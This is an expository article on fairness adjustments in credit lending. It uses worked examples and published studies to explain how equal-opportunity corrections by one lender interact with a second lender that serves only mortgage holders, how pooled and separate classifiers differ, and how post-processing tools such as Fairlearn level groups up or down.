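# Fairness adjustment when one lender serves everyone and another serves only one group

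## Two lenders, two groups and two ways to measure fairness

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decisions treat different groups of people and what to change when one group fares worse. Lending is a standard example. A lender may approve or reject applicants using a classifier, a rule that a computer learns from past loans. If the classifier rejects good borrowers more often in one group than in another, the lender can make a fairness adjustment by changing some of the trained classifier's decisions until the two rates match. Most research on these adjustments covers a single lender, but borrowers can often apply to several, and their chance of getting a loan then depends on every lender that will consider them.

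In a market with two lenders, one takes applications from everybody and the other lends only to people who have a mortgage. The first lender finds that it rejects good borrowers more often among mortgage holders than among other people, so it adjusts its classifier to equalize the rates. The second lender changes nothing. Taken alone, the first lender now treats the two groups alike by this measure. But mortgage holders could already try a second lender and everyone else could not, so the adjustment may have widened the gap between the groups in who gets a loan from either lender. Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz (2025) posed this problem in *Fairness under Competition* and tested it on real loan data. In their test, having a mortgage stands in for a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which a lender should not discriminate.

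People without a mortgage are group 0, and mortgage holders are group 1. The whole-pool lender serves both groups and learns from both groups' past loans. The single-group lender serves only group 1 and learns only from that group's past loans.

### What one lender gets wrong

Each applicant has features, a protected attribute and an outcome. The features are what the lender can see about the person's finances, such as income and payment history. The protected attribute is the person's group, 0 or 1. The outcome is whether the person would repay, which the lender must predict when it decides whether to lend.

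The simplest classifier is a cut-off on a credit score. *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, by Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, illustrates it with a bank that earns 300 dollars on a loan the borrower repays and loses 700 dollars on a default. A loan is therefore worth making only if the chance of repayment is above 70 per cent. Suppose a hundred applicants each have a 65 per cent chance of repaying. A classifier that works exactly as the bank intends would reject all of them, even though about 65 would have repaid.

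Each of those 65 is a false negative, someone the lender rejects who would have repaid. A false positive is someone the lender approves who then defaults. The table shows an invented whole-pool lender's decisions on 100 applicants from each group.

| | Group 0 (no mortgage) | Group 1 (mortgage) |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 40 | 64 |
| Would repay, rejected (false negatives) | 10 | 16 |
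| Would default, approved (false positives) | 5 | 5 |
| Would default, rejected | 45 | 15 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

A lender's false-negative rate is the share it rejects of the applicants who would repay. In group 0, 50 applicants would repay and the lender rejects 10 of them, so its false-negative rate there, written f0, is 0.2. In group 1, 80 would repay and it rejects 16 of them, so f1 is also 0.2.

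That equality is what Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, named equal opportunity. In their loan example, people who would pay back a loan must have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to:

Pr(approved, given would repay and group 0) = Pr(approved, given would repay and group 1)

This is the same as f0 = f1. The condition does not restrict how the lender treats people who would default. The lender in the table satisfies equal opportunity even though it approves 10 per cent of them in group 0 and 25 per cent in group 1. It fails a stricter requirement that Hardt and colleagues also define, called equalized odds, which covers both kinds of mistake.

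Demographic parity, another common requirement, compares approval rates among all applicants, whether or not they would repay. The lender fails it here, with 45 approvals in group 0 and 69 in group 1. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender can meet this requirement by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and that a classifier that made no mistakes would fail it whenever the groups repay at different rates.

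To check a lender for equal opportunity, an auditor needs to know each applicant's group, their outcome and the lender's decision. The auditor does not need to look inside the classifier or interpret its features, which Hardt and colleagues consider an advantage. The check also does not include other lenders' decisions about the same applicant.

### The market gap

The market gap takes all lenders into account. It is the difference between the two groups in the share of good borrowers, meaning people who would repay, who get at least one offer. Gradwohl and colleagues call it the level of Equal Opportunity under Competition, or EOC level. A level of zero means that good borrowers in both groups are equally likely to get an offer.

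Suppose the single-group lender rejects 20 of the 80 mortgage holders who would repay, so its false-negative rate, g, is 0.25. Suppose also that the whole-pool lender rejects 8 of those 20. Then 72 of the 80, or 90 per cent, get an offer from at least one lender. Group 0 has access only to the whole-pool lender, so its figure stays at 40 of 50, or 80 per cent. The market therefore has a gap of 10 percentage points in favour of mortgage holders, even though the whole-pool lender satisfies equal opportunity exactly.

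The market gap depends heavily on how many of group 1's good borrowers both lenders reject, and the three false-negative rates do not determine that number. If the two lenders' mistakes were independent, the single-group lender would reject a quarter of the 16 people whom the whole-pool lender turned away. That would leave 4 people without an offer, and 95 per cent of group 1's good borrowers would have one. If it rejected all 16, mortgage holders would gain nothing from the second lender and the market gap would be zero. Lenders that use similar information will probably fall between these two cases, since an applicant with a thin payment history is likely to look risky to both.

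The reverse is also possible. Suppose the single-group lender stays the same, but the whole-pool lender rejects 32 of the 80 good borrowers in group 1 instead of 16. Now f1 is 0.4 and f0 is 0.2, so the whole-pool lender fails equal opportunity. But if the single-group lender approves 16 of those 32, then 64 of the 80 have an offer, which is 80 per cent, the same as in group 0.

| | Whole-pool lender fails equal opportunity | Whole-pool lender satisfies equal opportunity |
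|---|---|---|
| f0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| f1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| g | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Good borrowers in group 0 with an offer | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Good borrowers in group 1 with an offer | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Market gap | 0 points | 10 points |

The two columns could show the same lender before and after a fairness adjustment. After the adjustment, the lender would approve 16 more good borrowers in group 1, 8 of whom already had an offer from the single-group lender.

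### Three ways for lenders to be separate

People use "disjoint" to describe lenders' data or customers in different situations, and the market gap behaves quite differently across them. These situations are easier to distinguish by looking at the support of a population or training set, which is the set of combinations of features and group that can appear in it. The single-group lender's training set has only mortgage holders in its support, so its classifier has had no examples from group 0 to learn from. Two training sets can also have the same support but no people in common, which would normally happen if one lender's records were split at random into two halves.

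Lenders with separate records may still serve the same applicants, who can then apply to both. In that case, the market can fail equal opportunity even if each lender satisfies it. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) gives a small example with two equally qualified groups. Everyone in the first group has a 75 per cent chance of approval each time they apply. In the second, half the people are certain of approval and half have a 50 per cent chance, which also averages 75 per cent. After two applications, 93.75 per cent of the first group have at least one approval, against 87.5 per cent of the second, because the second group's rejections fall on the same half of its people both times. Gradwohl and colleagues show more generally that when two lenders serve everyone and each satisfies equal opportunity, the market gap is proportional to the difference between the groups in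 how strongly the lenders' decisions correlate. Two of their experiments use this setup, with separate training data and shared applicants.

The lenders could instead divide the applicants between them, with one serving only people with a mortgage and the other only people without. Each applicant then has only one lender to apply to, so correlation between the lenders doesn't matter. The market gap is the difference between the two lenders' false-negative rates. Equal opportunity compares groups within a lender, and here neither lender has two groups to compare. In the model of Gradwohl and colleagues, each lender serves some subset of the borrowers, and this complete division is the extreme case.

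In the mortgage market, both groups can apply to the whole-pool lender, but only group 1 can also apply to the single-group lender. The single-group lender's training data is a subset of the whole-pool lender's. Equal opportunity is a meaningful test for the whole-pool lender because it serves both groups. But even when that lender passes, group 1 stays ahead by however many good borrowers the whole-pool lender rejects and the single-group lender approves. Gradwohl and colleagues treat this kind of unequal overlap as a cause of market gaps separate from correlation.

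### One offer is enough, and everyone asks

The market gap rests on the assumptions that each borrower applies to every lender that serves them and needs only one offer. A person with two offers therefore counts the same as a person with one.

For loans, it is reasonable to measure whether a borrower gets at least one offer. Dwork and Ilvento list credit and home loans among the cases where a person benefits mainly from a single acceptance, though they point out that a second job offer can help someone negotiate a better salary. A second loan offer could presumably help a borrower get a lower interest rate. Gradwohl and colleagues also consider a case where one offer is worth 1 to a borrower and two offers are worth k. If k is 2, each offer adds the same value. Two lenders that serve everyone and each satisfy equal opportunity then leave no difference in expected value between the groups,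 however their decisions correlate. Which group is disadvantaged can change when k goes from below 2 to above 2. For someone who wants to borrow one sum of money once, k is surely closer to 1 than to 2.

The assumption that everyone applies everywhere is harder to accept. Ray, Padmanabhan and Bouayad (2023) simulated 20 lenders and 100,000 people in *Systemic Fairness*. When everyone applied to all 20 lenders, the gap between the groups was small, because nearly every good borrower found a lender. The gap grew when members of the protected group applied to only three lenders, chosen at random, while everyone else applied to all 20. People have a reason to limit their applications, since a lender's check on their credit report can lower their score.

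In the two-lender market this would usually work against the effect that Gradwohl and colleagues describe. In the earlier equal-opportunity case, the whole-pool lender rejects 16 of the 80 good borrowers in the group that both lenders serve, and the single-group lender would approve 8 of those 16. If only half of those 8 apply, 68 of the 80 get an offer and the market gap is 5 points instead of 10. But people who have just been rejected have more reason than most to try again, so the share who apply to the second lender may be closer to the assumption than a count of all applications would suggest.

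### Earlier work on several deciders

Gradwohl and colleagues released their paper in May 2025 and published it at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They overstate its novelty when they present it as introducing the study of fairness with competing firms. In 2018 Dwork and Ilvento had already defined "OR fairness", which concerns a person's chance of at least one acceptance. They worked mainly with individual fairness, which requires that similar people have similar chances, and extended their results to group measures including equal opportunity. One of their theorems, which is close to the mortgage case, shows that lenders that are each fair can produce an unfair result when different people face different numbers of lenders. They rightly call this source of unfairness "a bit obvious".

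Ray and colleagues studied a still closer case in 2023. They measured equal opportunity both for each lender and for the market as a whole, and in their simulations a second lender narrowed the gap between the groups. Both lenders took applications from both groups, and the protected group started out with lower credit quality, so a second lender with a lower cut-off reached people in that group whom a strict lender had turned away. A second lender that serves only the group that already has more options does not have this effect, so their finding does not conflict with the mortgage example.

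The 2025 paper's main contribution, and its less obvious part, is to show what happens to the market gap when a lender that fails equal opportunity tries to correct itself. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) also starts from several lenders and a borrower who will accept at most one offer. It studies how lenders that learn from the same data set can avoid all rejecting the same good borrower. Its guarantees concern the chance that every classifier errs on a given person, or on a person drawn at random, and do not compare groups.

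## How a classifier trained on one group differs from one trained on all applicants

How much a second lender helps mortgage holders depends on how differently the two classifiers treat the same people. Both lenders use the same features, but they train their classifiers on different past loans.

### What training minimises

To train a classifier, a lender picks the rule with the lowest average loss on past loans from some family of possible rules. The loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. Logistic regression, a standard model in credit scoring, estimates each person's probability of repaying. Its loss on a loan is larger the less probable it rated the outcome that actually occurred. When the loans come from two groups, the average has two parts:

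average loss = (group 0's share of loans × average loss on group 0) + (group 1's share of loans × average loss on group 1)

The whole-pool lender minimises this sum, while the single-group lender minimises only the average loss on group 1.

Training on all applicants makes no difference to group 1 if the model is flexible enough. If the whole-pool lender's model takes group membership as an input and can apply unrelated rules to groups 0 and 1, it can minimise the error on each group separately. The best rule for group 1 is then the same one the single-group lender is looking for. Given unlimited loans from the same population, both lenders would find that rule and agree about every mortgage holder.

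A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions. If its size is unlimited, it can apply a separate rule to each group, because the first question can be about group membership. But Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2018) point out in *Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning* that the models people commonly use with many features are less flexible, because a fully flexible model would need far too much data.

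### One income coefficient for two groups

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. If the lender includes group membership as a feature, that feature's coefficient shifts the total by the same amount for everyone in the group. Income still has a single coefficient, so it can't count for more in one group than in the other.

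In an invented example, the whole-pool lender has 600 past loans from group 0 and 260 from group 1. The single-group lender has only the same 260 group 1 loans. Applicants fall into four income bands. The single-group lender uses only the band number, while the whole-pool lender also uses group membership. For now, suppose that every past applicant got a loan, so the records show who repaid.

Income predicts repayment more strongly in group 0 than in group 1. Each step up in income multiplies the odds of repaying (the number who repay divided by the number who default) by 6 in group 0 but only by 2 in group 1. Perhaps low-income mortgage holders are safer than their income suggests because a mortgage lender has already checked their finances.

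| Income band | Group 0, repaid | Group 0, whole-pool estimate | Group 1, repaid | Group 1, whole-pool estimate | Group 1, single-group estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10 of 100 | 16% | 12 of 20 | 32% | 60% |
| Second | 40 of 100 | 44% | 30 of 40 | 66% | 75% |
| Third | 160 of 200 | 77% | 60 of 70 | 89% | 86% |
| Highest | 192 of 200 | 94% | 120 of 130 | 97% | 92% |

The whole-pool lender's fit is a compromise that multiplies the estimated odds of repaying by about 4.3 per step in both groups. This is too steep for mortgage holders, so the estimates for those with low incomes are too low. If both lenders approve anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 70 per cent, the whole-pool lender rejects the two lower bands in both groups, while the single-group lender rejects only the lowest band.

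Among applicants like these, the whole-pool lender's false-negative rate is 0.12 on group 0 (50 of 402 good borrowers) and 0.19 on group 1 (42 of 222). It therefore fails equal opportunity, to the disadvantage of mortgage holders, even though it treated both groups' records the same way. The single-group lender's false-negative rate on group 1 is 0.05 (12 of 222).

Training on ten times as many loans in the same proportions would not change the estimates. Adding a second income coefficient that applies only to group 1 would make the whole-pool lender's estimates for mortgage holders match the single-group lender's exactly. Dwork and colleagues note that adding such a term for every feature of a linear classifier is equivalent to training a separate classifier for each group. Leaving out group membership would not change any decision here, but the estimate for the second band would be about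 50 per cent in both groups.

In the worst case, sharing coefficients does far more damage. Dwork and colleagues prove that for some populations the best single linear classifier has an error rate at least 25 percentage points higher than a pair of separate ones. *Fairness without Harm* (Ustun, Liu and Parkes, 2019) gives an example in which the same features predict opposite outcomes in two groups. Separate classifiers would each be wrong about a third of the time. A pooled classifier that ignores group learns the rule that suits the slightly larger group in the data, and misclassifies about two-thirds of the other group.

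In *To Split or Not to Split*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020) compared separate classifiers for each group with a single one that ignores group membership, judging each option by its results for the worse-served group. They found that splitting helps most when the groups' features largely overlap but people with the same features repay at different rates in the two groups. If the features barely overlap, a single flexible classifier can fit each group in its own region without knowing who belongs to which.

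Experiments on 40 public datasets compared splitting, which means training a separate classifier for each group, with training one classifier on everyone. Each dataset had at least 8,000 examples per group, and an arbitrary yes-or-no feature defined the groups. Splitting helped little wherever the two groups' best classifiers were similar. It helped a lot in the two datasets where those classifiers differed and the groups' features overlapped. Where both the classifiers and the features differed, the benefit was sometimes smaller with decision trees than with logistic regression, as expected, because decision trees are more flexible.

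### Evidence from credit

Differences like the one in the worked example seem to occur in credit data. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, a 2026 analysis of a model that predicts default, found that education influenced the model's predictions more for men than for women. The model still passed three standard fairness checks.

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), Coots, Bartlett and colleagues audited about 80,000 personal loans from an American online lending platform. The platform withheld its risk score, so they trained a substitute on the same features, without race or gender. This pooled model underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default and slightly overestimated women's. When they added race and gender as inputs, estimated and actual default rates matched in every group.

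Overall accuracy hardly changed. The chance that the model rated a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer rose from 66.5 to 66.7 per cent. But approvals would fall by 3 percentage points for Black borrowers and rise by 1.5 points for women. Two classifiers with almost the same overall accuracy can therefore approve different applicants within a particular group.

Coots and colleagues present the second model only as an illustration, because American fair-lending law forbids lenders to use race or gender in this way. A lender that serves all applicants may therefore be unable to remove the compromise even when it knows how. In their data, pooling favoured Black borrowers and worked against women, so the direction of the error varies. The pooled classifier is too harsh on group 1 in the worked example, but the theory does not guarantee this in general.

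### How many loans each lender can learn from

The worked example gave both lenders the same 260 loans from mortgage holders, but two lenders of equal size would have different numbers of these loans. If each had 860 past loans, all of the single-group lender's would come from mortgage holders, compared with about 260 of the whole-pool lender's. Random error in an estimated coefficient shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of loans, so if the whole-pool lender fitted a separate model for mortgage holders, its random errors would be about 1.8 times as large as the single-group lender's.

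Sharing coefficients makes the estimate for group 1 more precise by drawing on loans from group 0, provided income relates to repayment in much the same way in both groups. *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift*, a theoretical paper from 2026, considers a linear setting where the same coefficients hold throughout the data. It calculates how much one model trained on all the data outperforms the best-weighted combination of separately trained models.

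Wang and colleagues show that training a separate classifier for each group cannot hurt either group if data are unlimited, but that this is not guaranteed with a finite sample. The uncertainty in their result grows with the flexibility of the model and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples in the smaller group. According to a related result by Ustun and colleagues, when the apparent advantage of separate classifiers is half as large, a lender needs about four times as many examples to be confident that they really serve each group better.

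Dwork and colleagues train a classifier for each group but also include the other group's examples at a reduced weight, which they choose by testing on held-out data. A weight of 0 gives fully separate classifiers, and a weight of 1 counts everyone equally. They tried this with linear regression on 45 to 47 public datasets (the paper gives both figures), again with an arbitrary feature as the group and sometimes with as few as 100 examples in one group. Their method reduced error on many datasets and increased it on far fewer. But when they set the weight to 0, the separate classifiers did clearly worse on a number of datasets than a shared one that included group membership.

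Ustun and colleagues tested separate classifiers on five datasets covering income, medical diagnosis and criminal justice, with 4 to 12 groups in each. They counted a violation whenever a group would have been significantly better off with the pooled classifier or with another group's classifier. On data about rearrest, they trained a separate logistic regression for each of six groups. The largest gain in accuracy for any group was 11.5 percentage points, but there were three violations. Their method generates several ways of splitting the data and discards any that clearly leaves a group worse off on held-out data. On the rearrest data, it used two classifiers instead of six, and the largest gain was 2.2 points, with no violations. On data about sleep apnea, six separate classifiers produced no violations.

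Later work has made the warning more general. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) found that medical models that use group membership often fail to improve predictions for at least one group that supplies it. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) challenges the assumption that a group always benefits from a larger share of the training data. In its experiments, the benefit depended on how distinctly the model's internal representation separated the groups.

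Credit scorers face the same choice when they decide whether to divide customers into segments. According to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), they usually consider a separate scorecard for each distinct segment if there are enough data. Results are mixed, and one study reviewed in *Segment-Based Credit Scoring Using Latent Clusters in the Variational Autoencoder* (2018) found no significant improvement even when it chose the segments and fitted the models simultaneously.

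### Applicants unlike anyone in the records

A classifier's predictions for kinds of people missing from its training data are extrapolated from the people in that data. If the single-group lender applied its classifier to group 0 in the worked example, it would estimate a 75 per cent chance of repayment in the second income band, where only 40 per cent repay. It would approve all 100 of those applicants, and 60 would default. This costs the lender nothing while it serves only mortgage holders, but it would be a serious problem if the lender started serving everyone.

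Extrapolation can also make the lenders disagree about group 1. Suppose neither lender has ever lent to a mortgage holder in the lowest income band. The single-group lender's logistic regression would extend the trend it learned only from mortgage holders in higher bands. The whole-pool lender's regression would follow a steeper trend, learned partly from group 0. A decision tree might give the lowest band the same estimate as the band above it. More records would not settle the disagreement unless they included some mortgage holders in the lowest band.

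### Loans that nobody made

Gaps like these are normal in credit because a lender can only learn whether applicants repay if it approves them. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) studied what happens when a lender uses such records to correct its classifier.

Suppose a lender sets a separate cut-off for each group so that it would reject 10 per cent of the good borrowers in its records from each group. In the past it approved nearly everyone in group 0, so it will also reject about 10 per cent of all the good borrowers who apply from that group. In group 1 it approved only people with high scores. The good borrowers in those records therefore tend to have higher scores than good borrowers who apply from group 1 in general, and a cut-off that rejects 10 per cent of them might reject 30 per cent of all the good borrowers who apply.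 The lender would then satisfy equal opportunity in its records, but the false-negative rates among all applicants would differ by about 20 percentage points.

Kallus and Zhou call this remaining difference residual unfairness. They prove that if past screening made one group's records look more favourable than the other's across the range of possible cut-offs, the correction leaves that group worse off. They illustrate this with 100,000 simulated applicants, each described by their number of bank accounts and number of missed payments. Every classifier they adjusted to approve the same share of good borrowers from each group in the records, for shares from 58 to 95 per cent, still disadvantaged the group that past lending had disadvantaged.

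Which group the adjustment disadvantages depends on how the lender screened people. In real credit card data, Kallus and Zhou removed the tenth of cardholders with the lowest incomes and found that a fairness adjustment based on the remaining cardholders would disadvantage younger people over a range of cut-offs. When they instead removed the tenth with the lowest income per dependent, the adjustment would disadvantage older people.

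Past approvals do not bias measured false-negative rates if they depended only on group membership. A lender that had approved a random half of group 1 and a random nine-tenths of group 0 would have fewer records from group 1, but the false-negative rates in those records would still be right on average. If approvals also depended on other features, the lender can give more weight to approved borrowers who resemble the people it usually rejected. For example, if only one in five people with a given set of features got a loan, each of those borrowers counts five times. This weighting also requires records of rejected applicants, and it cannot work for kinds of applicants the lender never approved.

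The reweighting also assumes that, among people with the same features, those who took a loan are as likely to repay as those who didn't. Kallus and Zhou warn that this can fail when applicants who are more likely to repay are also more likely to have other options. Competition between lenders creates this situation. Coots and colleagues observe that lower-risk borrowers often turn down an offer or look for better terms elsewhere. In the two-lender market, only mortgage holders can go to the single-group lender, so the whole-pool lender's records of group 1 may leave out many of the lowest-risk borrowers.

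Coots and colleagues had data on more than 125,000 later applications, including rejected ones, but could observe repayment only for loans the platform funded. They estimated what would have happened if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first asked for, and the differences in profit between groups remained. This estimate accounts for approved applicants who turned down the loan, but not for applicants the platform rejected. Their audit covers prices and does not test whether approval decisions were fair.

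### When a second classifier helps

In the worked example, the single-group lender approves 30 of the 42 good mortgage holders whom the whole-pool lender rejects, which raises the share with at least one offer from 81 to 95 per cent. If the whole-pool lender added the missing income coefficient, it would reach 95 per cent by itself. Both lenders would then reject the same 12 people.

The value of a second lender depends on how much the two lenders' mistakes overlap, which Gradwohl and colleagues measure as a correlation. Training the classifiers on separate data usually reduces the overlap, but using different classifiers does not guarantee that more applicants receive an offer. A stricter second lender, for example, might approve only people who already have an offer from the first.

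The overlap can also change as both lenders make more loans, because disagreements that come from small samples fade. Disagreements that come from shared coefficients or past approvals can persist however many loans the lenders make.

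## How a fairness adjustment changes one lender's decisions

In the income-band example, the whole-pool lender fails equal opportunity because its false-negative rate is 0.12 on group 0 and 0.19 on group 1. It could train a new classifier, or keep the old one and correct its decisions afterwards, using a method from Hardt and colleagues. Gradwohl and colleagues assume this second approach, called post-processing, in their examples.

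### Overturning some decisions at random

When someone applies, the method uses only the classifier's decision and the applicant's group. To set it up, the lender also needs records of who repaid, to calculate the classifier's error rates in each group.

With so little information, the lender can't tell one rejected applicant in group 1 from another. It can only give them all the same chance of having the rejection overturned. The same goes for the applicants it approved. An adjustment therefore consists of four probabilities, two for each group: the chance p that an approval stands and the chance q that the lender overturns a rejection. If a group's false-negative rate was f and its false-positive rate (the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves) was a, the new rates are:

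new false-negative rate = f(1 − q) + (1 − f)(1 − p)

new false-positive rate = a·p + (1 − a)·q

The lender leaves every decision unchanged when p = 1 and q = 0. The other extremes are to approve everyone, reject everyone or reverse every decision. On a graph with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the share of good borrowers approved on the vertical axis, these four policies are the corners of a parallelogram. The lender can reach any point in the parallelogram but none outside it. Each group has its own parallelogram, and equal opportunity requires the lender to pick a point from each so that it approves the same share of good borrowers in both groups.

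Many pairs of points meet that requirement, so the lender also needs a loss function, which assigns a loss to each good borrower it rejects and each defaulter it approves. It then chooses the four probabilities that give the lowest total loss. Both the loss and the error rates are linear in those probabilities, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.

In the income-band example, the classifier rejected 60 people in group 1, of whom 42 would have repaid. The lender can level up by overturning 34 per cent of those rejections, or level down by withdrawing 7 per cent of its approvals in group 0. The table uses the same figures as for the earlier bank, which earns 300 dollars on a repaid loan and loses 700 on a default.

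| | Before | Levelling up | Levelling down |
|---|---|---|---|
| f0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| f1 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Change in good borrowers approved | | +14 | −26 |
| Change in defaulters approved | | +6 | −4 |
| Change in profit | | 0 | −$5,300 |

Levelling up is the best solution here, whether the lender measures results in dollars or in number of mistakes. But it makes some decisions random, so the classifier could reject two mortgage holders with identical finances and only one of them might still get a loan.

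### Cut-offs on a score

A lender that keeps its classifier's estimated probabilities can choose more carefully. Among the rejected mortgage holders, 75 per cent of those in the second income band repay, compared with 60 per cent of those in the lowest band. By approving 48 per cent of the second band and nobody in the lowest, the lender reaches the same false-negative rate with 5 extra defaulters instead of 6, and its profit rises by about 950 dollars.

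The lender still needs a lottery because everyone in group 1's second band has the same score. Hardt and colleagues show that if scores vary continuously, a lender can satisfy equal opportunity with one fixed cut-off for each group and no randomness. Equalized odds is harder to meet this way because each group's cut-off has to produce the right values for two error rates at once.

Hardt and colleagues also prove that post-processing can be as good as any other method. If the score is each applicant's true chance of repaying, given their features and group, no classifier that satisfies equal opportunity has a lower expected loss than the best one derived from that score. A score close to the true chance gives a result close to the best. This is less reassuring for a lender whose pooled classifier fits group 1 badly, because a new cut-off can correct a score that is too low for everyone in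 the group but not one that ranks them in the wrong order.

### Fairlearn's tools

Gradwohl and colleagues made the adjustments in their experiments with Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit. Its post-processing tool, ThresholdOptimizer, uses the method of Hardt and colleagues to set separate cut-offs for each group, which requires the applicant's group at the time of each decision. The toolkit's guide warns that separate rules might therefore count as disparate treatment under American anti-discrimination law.

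The tool usually reaches exact equality by choosing at random between two cut-offs. In the guide's example, which predicts whether hospital patients will return, the cut-off for women is 0.110 about 63 per cent of the time and 0.096 otherwise. A woman who scores between the two has a 37 per cent chance of a positive prediction. For men the cut-off is almost always 0.104. Fairlearn has let users accept a small remaining gap since version 0.13.0, except under equalized odds.

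Users also choose what the tool should maximize, and some of the options would be disastrous for a lender. Approving everyone and rejecting everyone both satisfy equal opportunity perfectly, so the tool will approve everyone if it maximizes only the share of good borrowers approved, and reject everyone if it maximizes only the share of defaulters rejected.

The toolkit can also apply fairness constraints during training. Fairlearn's *Reductions* guide describes a tool called ExponentiatedGradient, which retrains a classifier many times with different weights on the records each time. It needs each person's group during training but not when it makes decisions. The lender can set different costs for the two kinds of error and limit how far each group's rate may differ from the average. If two groups are on opposite sides of the average, the gap between them can be up to twice that limit. The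 tool produces a set of classifiers and picks one at random to decide each case.

Fairlearn's *Credit Loan Decisions* tests both tools, with equalized odds as the target, on records of 30,000 credit-card holders in Taiwan. The data include an added artificial feature that makes the model less accurate for women. With ThresholdOptimizer, the share of reliable payers wrongly predicted to default differed by only 0.3 percentage points between men and women, but the overall share rose from 20.8 to 27.0 per cent. The share for men had started below the average, so it rose by at least 6 points.

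ExponentiatedGradient produced 17 classifiers under one limit and 19 under another. Because a lender may not want random decisions, the example then uses a single classifier from these collections. Among borrowers who did not default, that classifier predicted default for 22.7 per cent of women and 14.5 per cent of men. Its collection was produced under a limit of one percentage point, but that limit applies to the collection as a whole on the training data and does not guarantee anything about a single classifier.

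### Which group's rate moves

Suppose a lender makes no mistakes about group 0. In group 1 it rejects 10 per cent of the good borrowers and approves half of those who would default, so f1 is 0.1 and its false-positive rate there, a1, is 0.5. The groups are equal in size, and a share r of each would repay. Gradwohl and colleagues use this kind of lender in their example of a harmful adjustment, but the calculation below is not theirs.

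To level down, the lender rejects a random tenth of group 0's good borrowers, all of whom it had correctly identified. To level up, it has to bring f1 to zero. It can't tell which of its rejections in group 1 were mistakes, so it must approve the whole group. As a share of one group's applicants, the extra errors are:

levelling down: f1·r

levelling up: (1 − a1)(1 − r) − f1·r

The table gives the results per 100 applicants in each group, along with two other ways of counting the cost.

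| | Half repay: down | Half repay: up | 80% repay: down | 80% repay: up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra errors | 5 | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Lost profit | $1,500 | $16,000 | $2,400 | $4,600 |
| Decisions changed | 5 | 30 | 8 | 18 |

If the lender counts errors, levelling down produces fewer of them when half of the applicants repay, but levelling up produces fewer when 80 per cent do. Levelling up becomes the better choice at a repayment rate of about 71 per cent. At the bank's prices, a default costs more than turning away a good borrower, so that point rises to about 85 per cent. Under Fairlearn's "balanced accuracy" objective, which gives good borrowers and defaulters equal weight however many there are of each, levelling down would be better in this case at any repayment rate.

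The last row matters for the argument of Gradwohl and colleagues. They use a lemma that for any two false-negative rates, there is a population where the best adjustment gives both groups the first rate, and another where it gives both the second. Hardt and colleagues measure an adjusted classifier's loss against true outcomes. The proof of the lemma instead counts how many original decisions change, so overturning a mistaken rejection counts the same as withdrawing a correct approval. For a lender that is perfect on group 0, levelling down therefore never changes more decisions than the alternative. Their example doesn't depend on this choice of measure, since counting true errors also leads to levelling down when half of the applicants repay. But the lemma shows only that such populations exist, not how common they are.

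### When lenders have scores, and when they can't use the group

Only one rate changes in these examples because the lender has only yes-or-no decisions or a few income bands to work with. Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, study scores that vary continuously and equal each applicant's true chance of repaying. They prove that if the lender may use group membership, the cheapest adjustment never lowers the approval rate of good borrowers in the worse-treated group and never raises it in the better-treated one. In general both cut-offs move, because applicants right at a cut-off are close to break-even. A small shift therefore costs the lender almost nothing, and two small shifts cost less than one large one.

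The newly approved applicants are riskier than those the lender already accepted. Yang and colleagues show that this lowers the average repayment rate among the worse-treated group's approved borrowers, and they point out that a default can damage a borrower's credit record. In the example where 80 per cent repay, levelling up approves 8 more people who repay and 10 more who default per 100 applicants in group 1.

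The effect is less predictable if the lender is not allowed to consider group membership, as with race or gender in American lending. It must treat everyone with the same features alike, so it can adjust only by being stricter about features typical of good borrowers in the better-treated group and more lenient about features typical of good borrowers in the other. Some people in each group, whom Yang and colleagues call "masked" candidates, have features more typical of the other group. Because of them, an adjustment can make both groups better off or both worse off.

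Both outcomes are possible in the income-band example. The third band contains 40 per cent of group 0's good borrowers but only 27 per cent of group 1's. If the lender turns away about half of that band, regardless of group, the false-negative rates rise from 0.12 for group 0 and 0.19 for group 1 to 0.33 for both. At the bank's prices, this is the cheapest way to satisfy equal opportunity without using group membership. To minimise errors instead, the lender would approve the whole second band and turn away 23 per cent of the third, which brings both rates to just under 0.12. That is better for both groups, although the lender turns away some people while approving others with lower incomes.

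Outside lending, experiments in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) found that existing fairness methods made image classifiers perform worse for every group, with the largest declines for the groups they had served best. The paper's explanation applies to highly flexible models, so the result may not carry over to a logistic regression on loan records. On tabular data, the kind lenders use, gains for one group have more often come with losses for the other.

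Levelling up has produced bad results too. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested adjustments to a system that warns universities about struggling students. One method brought men and women within 5 percentage points of each other on equal opportunity by labelling almost all the successful students "on track". It also gave that label to 84 per cent of the struggling women, up from 56 per cent, and 73 per cent of the struggling men, up from 41 per cent, so advisers would not see that those students needed help. When the researchers applied the same limit to students grouped by residency, the method gave every student the same negative prediction, which met the limit but made the predictions useless.

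### Is equality worth having if nobody gains?

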